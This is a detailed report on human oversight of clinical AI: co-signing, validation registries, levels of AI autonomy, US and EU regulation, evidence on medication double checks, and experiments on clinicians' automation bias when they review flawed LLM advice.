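# Co-signing and validation registries as safeguards for AI-assisted clinical decisions

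## What co-signing and validation registries are, and where they are required

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to inform, propose or carry out decisions about individual patients. Co-signing and validation registries are two safeguards against its mistakes. Under co-signing, a second clinician must approve a decision that a first clinician made with AI help for an individual patient. A validation registry is a shared record of which clinical AI tools exist and how people have tested each one. Ideally, the registry covers a tool before anyone uses it on a patient.

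*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows where each safeguard would apply. An endocrinologist scans a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and finds a nodule that looks like a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor follows the tool's recommendation, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, the doctor has to complete paperwork to justify the choice. If the tool then turns out to be right, the patient has lost time and the doctor may face a claim for the delay.

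A co-signer would review the endocrinologist's decision before it takes effect. Either following the tool or overriding it can harm the patient. If a hospital requires a second signature only when the doctor follows the tool, it might catch a needless biopsy, but it would miss a cancer that the tool flagged and the doctor dismissed. Requiring one only for overrides would leave the needless biopsy unchecked and make disagreeing with the tool more work than agreeing with it.

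A registry entry would be useful much earlier, when the hospital is choosing the tool, and perhaps again when the doctor is deciding how far to trust the flag. It could show how often the tool has called a harmless cyst suspicious, on which ultrasound machines, and in what kinds of patients, though it can't determine whether this particular nodule is benign.

### What the software does

What a reviewer looks at depends on the kind of software. Risk scores use data from the patient's record to estimate a probability, such as the chance that someone in the emergency department has sepsis. Image readers, like the thyroid tool, mark or classify findings on a scan. Text generators draft notes, summaries or lists of possible diagnoses, so the reviewer gets a page of prose in which one sentence may be wrong. Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that regulation also differs between these types. Diagnostic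 image readers come under medical device rules, while hospitals often build their own risk scores with no regulator involved. The text generators in primary care are often general-purpose products that nobody regulates as medical tools.

Agents are the newest kind. They carry out steps as well as giving advice. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* describes systems that query health records, look up guidelines, run calculations and write structured reports, many of them within a fixed set of permitted actions and with human approval for the high-impact ones. An agent can also prepare an order for a drug or a test. Drafting that order for a clinician to approve and placing it unprompted are different levels of agency, as *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* stresses, and a scale from Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, turns on the same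 difference. It has five levels. (The thyroid examples below are illustrations and do not come from Liu and Liu.)

| Level | Name | What the software may do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Supply information | Shows the guideline on thyroid nodules |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend | Flags the nodule and suggests a biopsy |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action that a clinician must authorise for this patient | Fills in the biopsy order and waits |
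| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Act within set limits, with no authorisation of the individual case | Books repeat scans for low-risk nodules |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage care over time and adapt it | Runs the follow-up for years and changes it as results come in |

The level applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, not to the product, so the same software could be at A1 for biopsies and A3 for repeat scans. The boundary between A2 and A3 matters most for co-signing. At A2, Liu and Liu want explicit and informed authorisation of each case before the software releases the action, and a hospital could just as easily require two authorisations as one. At A3 the software acts without authorisation of each case, so there is no first clinician's decision to co-sign. People can only set the limits beforehand, watch the system run, or check the results afterwards.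 The scale is a proposal, and Liu and Liu leave it to later evaluation to determine whether two hospitals would put the same tool at the same level.

### One signature or two, before or after

Most "human in the loop" arrangements use sign-off, in which a single clinician approves the AI output before it takes effect. Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors and dentists in legal disputes, describes sign-off as the model in most current frameworks, including its own. Co-signing adds a second clinician. The first clinician compares the AI output with the patient, and the co-signer then reviews the answer the first clinician reached with the AI's help.

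Second signatures in medicine are much older than AI. Senior doctors countersign trainees' notes, two nurses check a high-risk drug before one of them gives it, and in many countries two radiologists read every screening mammogram. These practices differ in two ways that also apply to AI.

One difference is when review happens. Prospective review comes before a decision takes effect, and retrospective review comes after. For example, a senior doctor at a clinic might review fifty AI-assisted decisions at the end of each month. This retrospective review can expose a faulty tool, but too late for some of those patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that oversight is most meaningful before an irreversible or high-consequence action, rather than as a nominal last step. Review can also happen while the AI acts. A diagram from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA)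 distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves before the AI acts, from a human "on the loop", who supervises as it acts and intervenes if necessary.

The other is what the checker has already seen. In an independent check, the second person gives an answer before seeing or hearing the first person's, while in a primed check they already know it. A co-signer who opens the thyroid patient's record, reads "AI: highly suspicious" and "impression: benign cyst, no biopsy", and then looks at the scan is doing a primed check. To make it independent, the hospital would have to show the co-signer only the scan and record their answer before revealing the AI result and the written impression. An ordinary co-signature on a colleague's note is a primed check unless someone designs the process differently.

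The same choice arises one step earlier, between the first clinician and the software. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes setups in which the clinician judges before seeing the AI output from those in which the output is visible from the start. A rule that only requires "two clinicians" therefore doesn't specify whether both, one or neither may see the AI's answer before forming a view.

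A signature does not prove that anyone checked what was signed. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, who name four conditions for real oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. A co-signing rule most obviously puts pressure on clinicians' time, because each approval adds another on-screen prompt. Clinicians already suffer from alert fatigue, in which they pay less attention to warnings as the number grows, especially when most are unhelpful.

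### What "validated" means

Validating a clinical AI tool means testing it on patients whose outcomes the testers already know. The results depend heavily on which patients they use. Internal validation uses cases from the developers' original dataset that they held back while building the tool. External validation uses patients from other places or periods, and local validation uses patients from the hospital that will run the tool. The thyroid tool could pass an internal test on scans from the hospitals where its developers trained it, pass an external test in another country, and still do badly in a clinic with older ultrasound machines.

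The tool could also mislead without getting any worse at reading scans. In an invented but plausible example, it flags 90% of malignant nodules and wrongly flags 20% of benign ones. At a specialist centre where 300 of every 1,000 nodules are malignant, it flags 270 cancers and 140 harmless nodules, so about 66% of its flags are right. At a clinic where only 50 of every 1,000 are malignant, it flags 45 cancers and 190 harmless nodules, so about 19% of its flags are right. An endocrinologist who overrides a flag therefore runs a much higher risk of dismissing a cancer at the specialist centre than at the clinic. Because results depend on the setting, a buyer learns little from the word "validated" alone, and a useful registry entry has to state where, when and on whom the tool was tested. Developers often put these facts in a model card, a standard summary of a tool's purpose, training data,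 performance and limits.

A registry entry would still not settle how well an algorithm must perform. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked at a conference whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be enough for a sepsis algorithm, and answered that nobody knows.

### Who is asking for them

Specialists in medical informatics have made some of the most detailed proposals for a registry or something close to one. *Toward a responsible future* (Labkoff, Oladimeji and colleagues, 2024) reports the conclusions of a 2023 working group and workshop that brought together more than 200 clinicians, developers, lawyers, officials and patients. It proposes a "nutrition label" for AI decision support, a process for certifying tools, and a national centre that collects reports of harm. It also proposes recording,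 for each use of a tool, what someone asked the AI, what it answered, and whether a clinician reviewed the answer and agreed. That last item would at least let a hospital count how often its reviewers disagree with a tool. The American Medical Association, in *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, likewise calls for validation standards and physician oversight, but does not specify that two physicians must be involved.

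Proposals for review by a second clinician tend to require it only for some tasks. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* offers hospitals a four-tier scheme that sorts tasks by clinical risk, urgency, how easily someone can verify the output, and how much the task depends on a physician's grasp of context. Triggers such as severe or irreversible harm or conflicting evidence move a task to a higher level of review, and the hospital's rules determine who may act, who must attest and when a second review is necessary.

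*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) divides governance into three layers: central (a regulator or national laboratory), local (the hospital) and individual (the provider). A registry would serve the central and local layers, while co-signing adds another person to the individual one. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that the individual layer already carries too much responsibility. In their view, "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are short of time and can't reliably catch the errors of a system whose workings they can't see.

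### What the law requires

No country or US state appears to require a second clinician to approve a decision made with AI help. What the law does contain is review by one clinician, in several strengths, and much of it has not yet taken effect. (Registration of tools is a separate matter with separate rules.)

In the United States the federal text that people cite most is guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version about three weeks old, explains which decision-support software Congress has excluded from the definition of a device. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

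1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information of the ordinary kind, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or offers recommendations to a health professional, and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so as not to rely primarily on them.

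The fourth criterion concerns whether the maker intends the software to let clinicians review its advice. It doesn't require them to do so, though Toro-Tobon and colleagues list the FDA among the bodies that recommend review and approval. A product that meets all four criteria is not regulated as a device, whether or not any given doctor reviews its output, and the guidance is not binding in any case. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the advice. So a program that estimates a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can stay outside the FDA's focus, while one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't. The thyroid tool is a device because it reads ultrasound images and so fails the first criterion.

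The European Union comes closer to a general duty. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

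Article 14 contains a two-person rule that resembles a co-signing requirement, but it covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd on camera, and does not extend to medicine. Under the rule, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

Most AI medical devices will nonetheless fall under the rest of Article 14. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a device that needs an outside body to certify it under EU device law automatically counts as high-risk under the AI Act, and the great majority of AI devices need this certification. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 give high-risk AI inside regulated products,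 including medical devices, until 2 August 2028 to comply, a year later than before. Stand-alone high-risk systems, which include software for emergency patient triage, have until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The 2028 deadline may end up covering less for medical devices, because Taylor Wessing notes that the European Commission has proposed making device law the main framework and applying the AI Act to them only to a limited extent.

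American states have acted faster and more narrowly. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) counts 46 bills this year on the use of AI in health care settings, seven of which became law in six states. The laws on clinician review mostly concern mental health. In Colorado and Maine, a therapist may not let AI produce treatment plans or recommendations without reviewing them. In Vermont, the professional must review and approve the services. A stricter Texas rule requires behaviour analysts to personally review all AI-assisted treatment material, verify that it is accurate and evidence-based, and document the verification in the client's file. Outside mental health, Avalere Health's *State Oversight of AI in Healthcare* describes a broader Texas requirement that practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment planning review the records it generates. Alabama, Colorado, Georgia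 and Minnesota have also barred insurers from refusing coverage based on AI alone, though these laws govern payment, not care.

In a pilot with the company Doctronic, Utah is testing how far review can be reduced when AI helps renew existing prescriptions. Tanner reported in November 2026 that a licensed practitioner still authorises every request, which would put the pilot at A2 on Liu and Liu's scale. Even so, the state's medical licensing board recommended in April that the programme be suspended, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment.

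The review requirement in California's new law, AB 1979, was weakened as the bill moved through the legislature. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the April text describes a duty to ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on AI output, and that a licensed professional exercises independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision. By July, the Board was describing a duty to take "reasonable steps" so that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise such judgment. The later text no longer requires the review to happen, only that it be possible. The July version still bars a facility from letting AI independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people. The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026.

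A companion law, SB 503, comes closer to serving the purpose of a registry. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* explains that developers must give buyers of decision-support systems a summary of the training data, a description of how they evaluated the system, and its known risks of bias. These documents go to the buyer rather than into a public record. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

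On the same day, the governor vetoed AB 2575, which addressed liability and would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding an AI tool. He objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would end up ruling on clinical standards. He also vetoed SB 903, a bill on AI in mental health, because its restrictions extended to direct approval of routine screening results. In Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Azra Bihorac concludes from these decisions that the state has strengthened the requirement that judgment stay with the clinician, but without the proposed protections for clinicians who use that judgment to disagree with a tool.

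## How much a second reviewer can catch: the arithmetic and the record of double checks

What a co-signer adds depends mostly on how many of the first clinician's misses the co-signer misses too. The arithmetic is short:

errors that remain = errors made × share the first person misses × share of those that the second person also misses

Suppose the clinicians at a hospital make 10,000 decisions with AI help, and the AI output is wrong in 500 of them. (These figures and the calculations based on them below are illustrative.) The first clinician catches 60% of the wrong outputs, which leaves 200. A co-signer who also catches 60% would stop 120 of those and leave 80. A co-signer who catches only 20% would stop 40 and leave 160, although the hospital pays for the same number of signatures in both cases.

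A co-signer sees only the errors that a colleague has already missed. If the co-signer catches 60% of a fresh sample of errors when tested alone, using that rate in the multiplication gives 80, which is nearly always too optimistic.

The formula also leaves out errors that the co-signer adds. After the first review, 9,800 of the 10,000 decisions are right. If the co-signer talks the first clinician out of 1% of those, that adds 98 errors, more than the 40 that the weaker co-signer catches. In a medication room, a false alarm usually means another look at the syringe, but for a patient with a thyroid nodule it could mean a biopsy. Studies of double checks mostly measure how many errors people catch or miss, so they give little idea of how large this effect would be.

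### Why the second person tends to miss the same errors

Some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the 500 wrong outputs are blatant, and any clinician catches 90% of them, while the other half are subtle, and any clinician catches 30%. The average is still 60% and the first clinician still misses 200, but 175 of those are subtle. A co-signer of equal skill who hasn't seen the first clinician's answer catches about 75 of the 200, leaving 125. So the two clinicians' misses are correlated even when they check independently.

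The cause of an error may still be present when the second person checks. *Independent Double Checks* (Institute for Safe Medication Practices, 2019) separates errors that arise inside one person's head, such as a slip in calculating a dose, from errors that come from the surroundings, such as a badly designed drug label. A second person will rarely make the same slip but can easily misread the same label, even when checking independently. A wrong AI output is much more like the label, because both clinicians see it and neither produced it.

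Engineers who study nuclear control rooms have reached a similar view. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), a guide to one method of estimating how often operators fail, attributes linked failures to a misunderstanding of the situation that persists from one action to the next. Later errors are more likely until new information corrects the misunderstanding. An operator who understands the situation but presses the wrong button is no more likely to make a later error than before.

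Whaley and Kelly give the example of a reactor that lost about 2,000 gallons of coolant during a shutdown because a valve opened and stayed open. The operators noticed and isolated the leak within 17 minutes. If the operators had disbelieved their instruments, the falling level would eventually have disturbed the pumps and set off alarms, so Whaley and Kelly treat the operators' next chance to act as independent of the first. They don't think a different crew or a long delay guarantees independence, since a whole organisation can share a mindset. A co-signer who opens the same patient record and reads the same AI flag gets no equivalent of the alarms, but might get one by examining the patient.

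The nuclear industry also has equations for this. Its Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from 1983, starts with the rate at which a person would fail at a task if nothing linked it to an earlier failure, and then moves that rate some way towards certain failure:

share the second person misses = d + (1 − d) × k

Here k is the second person's ordinary miss rate and d is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. With k at 40%, as in the hospital example, the five standard levels give these results:

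| Dependence | d | Second clinician misses | Wrong outputs that remain, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 40% | 80 |
| Low | 5% | 43% | 86 |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 49% | 97 |
| High | 50% | 70% | 140 |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 200 |

The co-signer who catches only 20% of the remaining errors has a d of about 67%, between high and complete.

The standard values warrant caution. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park tried to estimate d from the errors of student operators on a nuclear simulator. For eight pairs of actions they got values from about 20% to 100%, each based on one or two cases in which both actions failed. The actions were also successive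 steps in running a plant, not one person checking another's work, so the equation is useful here mainly for describing other results.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

ISMP gives a much more encouraging figure for medication safety, stating that independent double checks can detect up to 95% of errors. That would cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. A co-signer with that detection rate would miss only 10 of the 200 errors in the hospital example.

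*Double Checks Are Worth the Time They Take* (Pharmacy Times, 2003) reports that independent checkers found 93% to 97% of the artificial errors that researchers planted in simulated pharmacy orders and medication carts. ISMP also cites a 1998 study of dispensing errors that found a detection rate of 95%. These are good results for the specific job of checking whether a product matches an order.

Double checks catch fewer errors in some other tasks, several of which ISMP lists in the same article. A study of drug errors in anaesthesia found a detection rate of 58%. In an emergency-care simulation, pairs of nurses caught every wrong vial but only 33% of wrong doses. At a 33% detection rate, a 10% error rate would fall to 6.7%.

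Routine pharmacy checks also catch fewer than 95% of errors. At one teaching hospital, observers watched technicians fill 140,755 doses over seven months and found errors in 5,075 of them. The pharmacists who verified the doses caught 79% of these errors, which would have sent nearly 1,100 faulty doses to the wards. A 95% catch rate would have left about 250. A panel of physicians judged that almost a quarter of the missed errors could have harmed a patient.

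The most relevant result for AI comes from a Canadian simulation of chemotherapy, in which ten nurses checked infusion pumps that a colleague had programmed. They caught 80% to 90% of wrong pump settings, depending on which of two checklists they used, and 45% to 60% of mismatches between the drug label and the order. They caught 15% of drugs about to go to the wrong patient with the old checklist and 80% with a new one that included an explicit instruction to compare the wristband with the label. But they caught none of the clinically wrong orders in 30 chances, although the new checklist had a graphic prompting them to stop and ask whether the order made sense.

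Ten nurses is a tiny sample, but it isn't surprising that people are better at comparing two numbers than at noticing that both are inappropriate. A co-signer reviewing an AI-assisted diagnosis mostly has to judge whether the diagnosis is sound, so the 95% figure is a poor guide to what they would catch.

### What observers saw on the wards

Simulations with planted errors show what people can catch when they know they are being studied, but there is little evidence from ordinary shifts. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) found only one randomised trial in a clinical setting, on geriatric wards in Australia. Nurses who gave medicines in pairs made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses, against 2.98 for nurses working alone. That is one fewer error for about every 1,160 doses. The trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which miss many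 errors.

Koyama and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched again, found 13 studies, and rated three as good. One of these three linked double checks to fewer errors, one showed no significant link, and one only measured how often nurses did the check. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. Only three reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones, in which the second person already knows the answer they are confirming. Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say that double checking reduces errors or harm.

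ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* (2019) is a reply to that review. ISMP agrees that most of the studies are weak, but argues that all seven studies comparing error rates, including both of the good ones, favoured double checks.

Part of this dispute is about how to read one small trial. Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, put 43 pairs of nurses through the emergency-care simulation mentioned above. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs caught a wrong dose, against two of the 22 single-checking pairs. The odds of catching it were five times higher with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to about 28, so the trial can't quite rule out no effect. Koyama and colleagues count this as no significant association, while ISMP counts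 it as a point in favour. With so few pairs, both readings are defensible. (The two groups also handled different drugs, insulin for the double checks and midazolam for the single ones, which may explain part of the gap.)

ISMP's claim about "all seven" studies is harder to defend. One of the seven compared a hospital before and after it switched from double to single checking. Alsulami and colleagues cite five reported errors in seven months with double checks and four in a similar period without them. Those numbers are too small to support a conclusion, but they don't favour double checks.

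Far better data came from a children's hospital in Sydney, where trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Hospital policy required an independent check for most drugs and included step-by-step instructions and a flow chart. For the remaining drugs, nurses could ask for a check.

| | Check required | Check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
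| Independent double checks | 36 | 7 |
| Primed double checks | 3,296 | 409 |
| Errors per 100 doses, with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, without one | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |
| Odds ratio for a more severe error (95% interval) | 0.86 (0.65–1.15) | 0.75 (0.57–0.99) |

An odds ratio below 1 means fewer or milder errors with a double check, and an interval that includes 1 means that the data are compatible with no effect. (The error rates look alarming because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from timing.)

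Where the policy required an independent check, nurses performed it 1% of the time and did a primed check 92.5% of the time. The primed checks made no detectable difference to errors or their severity. That comparison is weaker than it looks from the totals, because only 231 required checks were missing or incomplete, and those may have involved unusual doses. The 43 independent checks were too few to show whether independent checking works.

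Almost nobody followed the instructions, and a 2016 study cited by ISMP suggests one reason. Only a quarter of practitioners in the study thought independence was essential to a good double check, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and also found practical obstacles, such as interruptions, crowded medication rooms, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. They warn that a record of a completed check doesn't show that it was independent, or that anyone thought about what they were checking.

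Optional checks were associated with fewer and milder errors, even though nearly all of them were primed, so priming alone can't make a check useless. Nurses with under two years' experience were more likely to ask for one. Perhaps a nurse who asks has a real doubt, so the colleague looks properly. Nurses who ask may also be more careful anyway, and an observational study can't separate these explanations very well.

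Simulations show that a double check can take place and still catch nothing. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), staff preparing an opioid in a simulation completed a median of one of the double check's seven items. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that were present before the nurses' double check, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses went over the step containing the error together without noticing it. In the other 15, they presumably never discussed it.

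### A direct test of independent checks

A better test of independent checking appeared in March 2026. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals took part, in pairs, in 41 two-hour simulations with planted drug errors. Each pair gave some drugs with one nurse checking alone and others with both checking independently, in random order. Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors with single checks and 77.7% with independent double checks.

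Independent checks help, but much less than multiplying the miss rates predicts. A nurse checking alone missed 33.7% of the errors. If a second nurse had also missed 33.7% of the errors the first missed, the pair would have missed about 11%. The pairs actually missed 22.3%, about two-thirds of what one nurse missed alone. In the THERP equation, that means a d of about 49%, almost exactly "high" dependence, even though the nurses checked separately. A co-signer as effective as the second nurse would catch about a third of the 200 errors in the hospital example and leave about 132. This conversion is rough because it assumes the first nurse works just as carefully when a second check is coming.

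The effect also differed greatly with nurses' experience. Among nurses with at least five years' experience, detection rose from 63.2% alone to 82.5% with an independent double check. Among less experienced nurses, it fell from 73.0% to 67.0%, a drop small enough to be chance. On these numbers, a hospital that requires only "a second clinician" could get a substantial benefit or none, depending on who does the check.

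### Diffusion of responsibility

The less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Psychologists call this social loafing. It is closely related to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person takes less care because someone else is also responsible.

If this happens with co-signing, the second clinician adds a check but also raises the first clinician's miss rate. Suppose the first clinician would catch 60% of the 500 wrong AI outputs when working alone, but catches only 50% when they know a co-signer will look next. That leaves 250 errors. A co-signer who catches 20% of those reduces the total to 200, the same number the first clinician would have missed alone.

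In the interviews and questionnaires that Alsulami and colleagues reviewed, some nurses said that double checking reduced their sense of responsibility and might lead to errors. ISMP reports that many practitioners see sharing responsibility as the main purpose of the check, which is understandable but is a different aim from finding mistakes.

Differences in rank can also weaken a double check. ISMP acknowledges that in the trial by Douglass and colleagues, a more experienced second nurse sometimes dissuaded a less experienced first nurse from acting on a suspected error. In those cases the check made things worse, because the first nurse had been right to worry. When a senior doctor countersigns a trainee's order, the trainee may likewise drop a sound objection because the senior disagrees, or take less care because the senior will check the order. A junior co-signer may also be reluctant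 to challenge a consultant.

Boredom can also make a co-signer less likely to notice errors. In the hospital example, 1 in every 50 decisions that reach the co-signer is wrong, so the co-signer sees an average of 49 correct decisions for each error. ISMP notes that people who rarely find a mistake begin to doubt that checking is worthwhile, and lists habitual checking "with little real appraisal" among the common reasons that checks fail.

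### The case for fewer checks

ISMP accepts most of these criticisms. It says hospitals require double checks for far too many things and then do them badly. It recommends a few independent checks at the most dangerous points, with enough time to do them properly, rather than a check for every high-alert drug, every child or every high-risk task. It complains that very few of the studies in the 2019 review tested anything like this.

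A co-signer can stop more errors by reviewing only the decisions where errors are most likely. Suppose that 2,000 of the hospital's 10,000 decisions contain 120 of the 200 remaining errors. A co-signer who reviews only those 2,000, and has time to catch 60% of the errors in them, stops 72, whereas one who hurries through all 10,000 and catches 20% stops 40. But this only works if the hospital can tell in advance where the errors are likely to be. For drugs it has a fair idea, because a mistake with intravenous insulin or chemotherapy is obviously dangerous. For a new AI tool, it would need local validation to find out which patients the tool gets wrong.

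ISMP wants a hospital to decide, before adding a check, what error the check is supposed to catch and whether something else would catch it better. Barcode scanning, for instance, is more reliable than a colleague for confirming the right drug and the right patient. ISMP also gives the example of a chemotherapy patient whose body surface area is calculated repeatedly by the prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists, while nobody confirms that the treatment is due on that day of that cycle. Similarly, two clinicians might both carefully reread an AI tool's output without either asking whether the tool's makers ever tested it on patients like this one.

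Limited evidence supports the selective approach. The optional checks in Sydney are consistent with it. A cancer centre in Singapore dropped mandatory double checks after trying and failing to make them independent, and reported errors fell from between six and eight a year to four. These figures come from incident reports, so the fall could easily be due to chance or a change in reporting. ISMP still lacks a trial on real wards showing that a few well-chosen independent checks reduce harm.

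### From drug doses to AI advice

Most medication checks don't involve automated advice, so they can't show directly what happens when two people receive the same bad recommendation. An aviation study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) comes closer. It compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to follow a wrong automated instruction that other information contradicted, and just as likely to miss a problem that the automation failed to report. Training about automation bias reduced the first type of error but not the second.

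*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the wider research, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. If the same holds in a clinic, two clinicians looking at the same AI output could be little better than one. The finding about teams is probably less relevant to a co-signer who hasn't seen the output, since team members normally work from the same automated system.

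Independence therefore matters more for AI than for drug doses, and it may also be easier to arrange. In Sydney, it depended on two busy people in a medication room not telling each other what they were doing, and they managed it 1% of the time despite a written policy. With AI, the software can hide the earlier answers until the co-signer has entered one. The same method could work for a second pathologist reading a slide or a second radiologist reading a mammogram. It would remove the most obvious source of priming, but it couldn't stop the two clinicians from talking outside the software, and it wouldn't make subtle errors easier to see.

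According to Whaley and Kelly, a new perspective from outside the crew can correct a shared misunderstanding. By that reasoning, a co-signer who has different training or has spoken to the patient should catch more of the first clinician's misses than an equally skilled colleague who looks at the same screen.

In the chemotherapy simulation, the new checklist told nurses to copy down the pump settings before looking at the order, so that they wouldn't know what to expect, but they caught no more wrong settings than before. The researchers suspected that the bias had only moved to a later step, when the nurses compared their notes with the order and saw what they expected to see. A co-signing system could have the same problem if it hides the AI output at first and then leaves the co-signer to decide whether the two answers agree. It would be safer for the software to compare the recorded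 answers and hold the decision until the two clinicians have discussed any difference.

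## Experiments on clinicians who review AI advice

Sign-off and co-signing work only if a clinician notices when the AI output is wrong. Researchers mostly test this by giving clinicians written cases with AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and scoring their answers.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, reports an experiment run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 44 physicians who had finished a 20-hour course on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The course covered what the models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside conventional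 references.

Twenty-two of the physicians received unaltered recommendations from the model GPT-4o. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
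|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's advice had no planted errors. If those physicians did as well as the control group on those three cases, they named the correct leading diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

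The 62% figure may overstate how often clinicians would reach the right diagnosis when they have to sign off on flawed AI advice. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, whereas a clinician who has to approve an AI output can't simply leave it unopened. If the physicians who didn't consult ChatGPT performed like the control group, those who read the flawed advice got the diagnosis right about half the time. This estimate is rough, because the physicians who chose to consult ChatGPT may differ from those who didn't.

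The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the drop in scores came from the wrong advice itself. Some physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis because of it. Others may have been just as wrong on their own, and scored lower only because they didn't get the good advice that the control group got. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did include a baseline, and incorrect AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it. So wrong advice does at least some harm beyond the absence of good advice.

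There was no untrained group either. The 20 hours of training may have helped, but they clearly didn't make the physicians immune.

Written cases differ from clinical work in ways that could bias the result in either direction. A physician with a real patient can repeat the examination, order another test or wait a day, and any of these might expose a wrong recommendation. On the other hand, the physicians in the trial had about 12 minutes per case and knew that somebody would mark their answers, a combination few clinics offer.

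### Ratings from other models

The same group then tested a way to help physicians spot the bad advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw the recommendations alone, while the treatment group also saw two cues:

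- a statement of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, to set expectations
- a numeric accuracy rating for the recommendation on that case, with a coloured traffic light, based on the average verdict of three LLMs from different model families

The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain for something that takes a few seconds to read, though the interval is wide enough to include a very small effect. Because both groups received flawed advice, the trial doesn't show how much of the resulting drop in scores the cues prevented. It also tested the two cues only together. The case-specific rating probably accounted for most of the gain, because a physician can't use a general accuracy figure to identify which cases to worry about.

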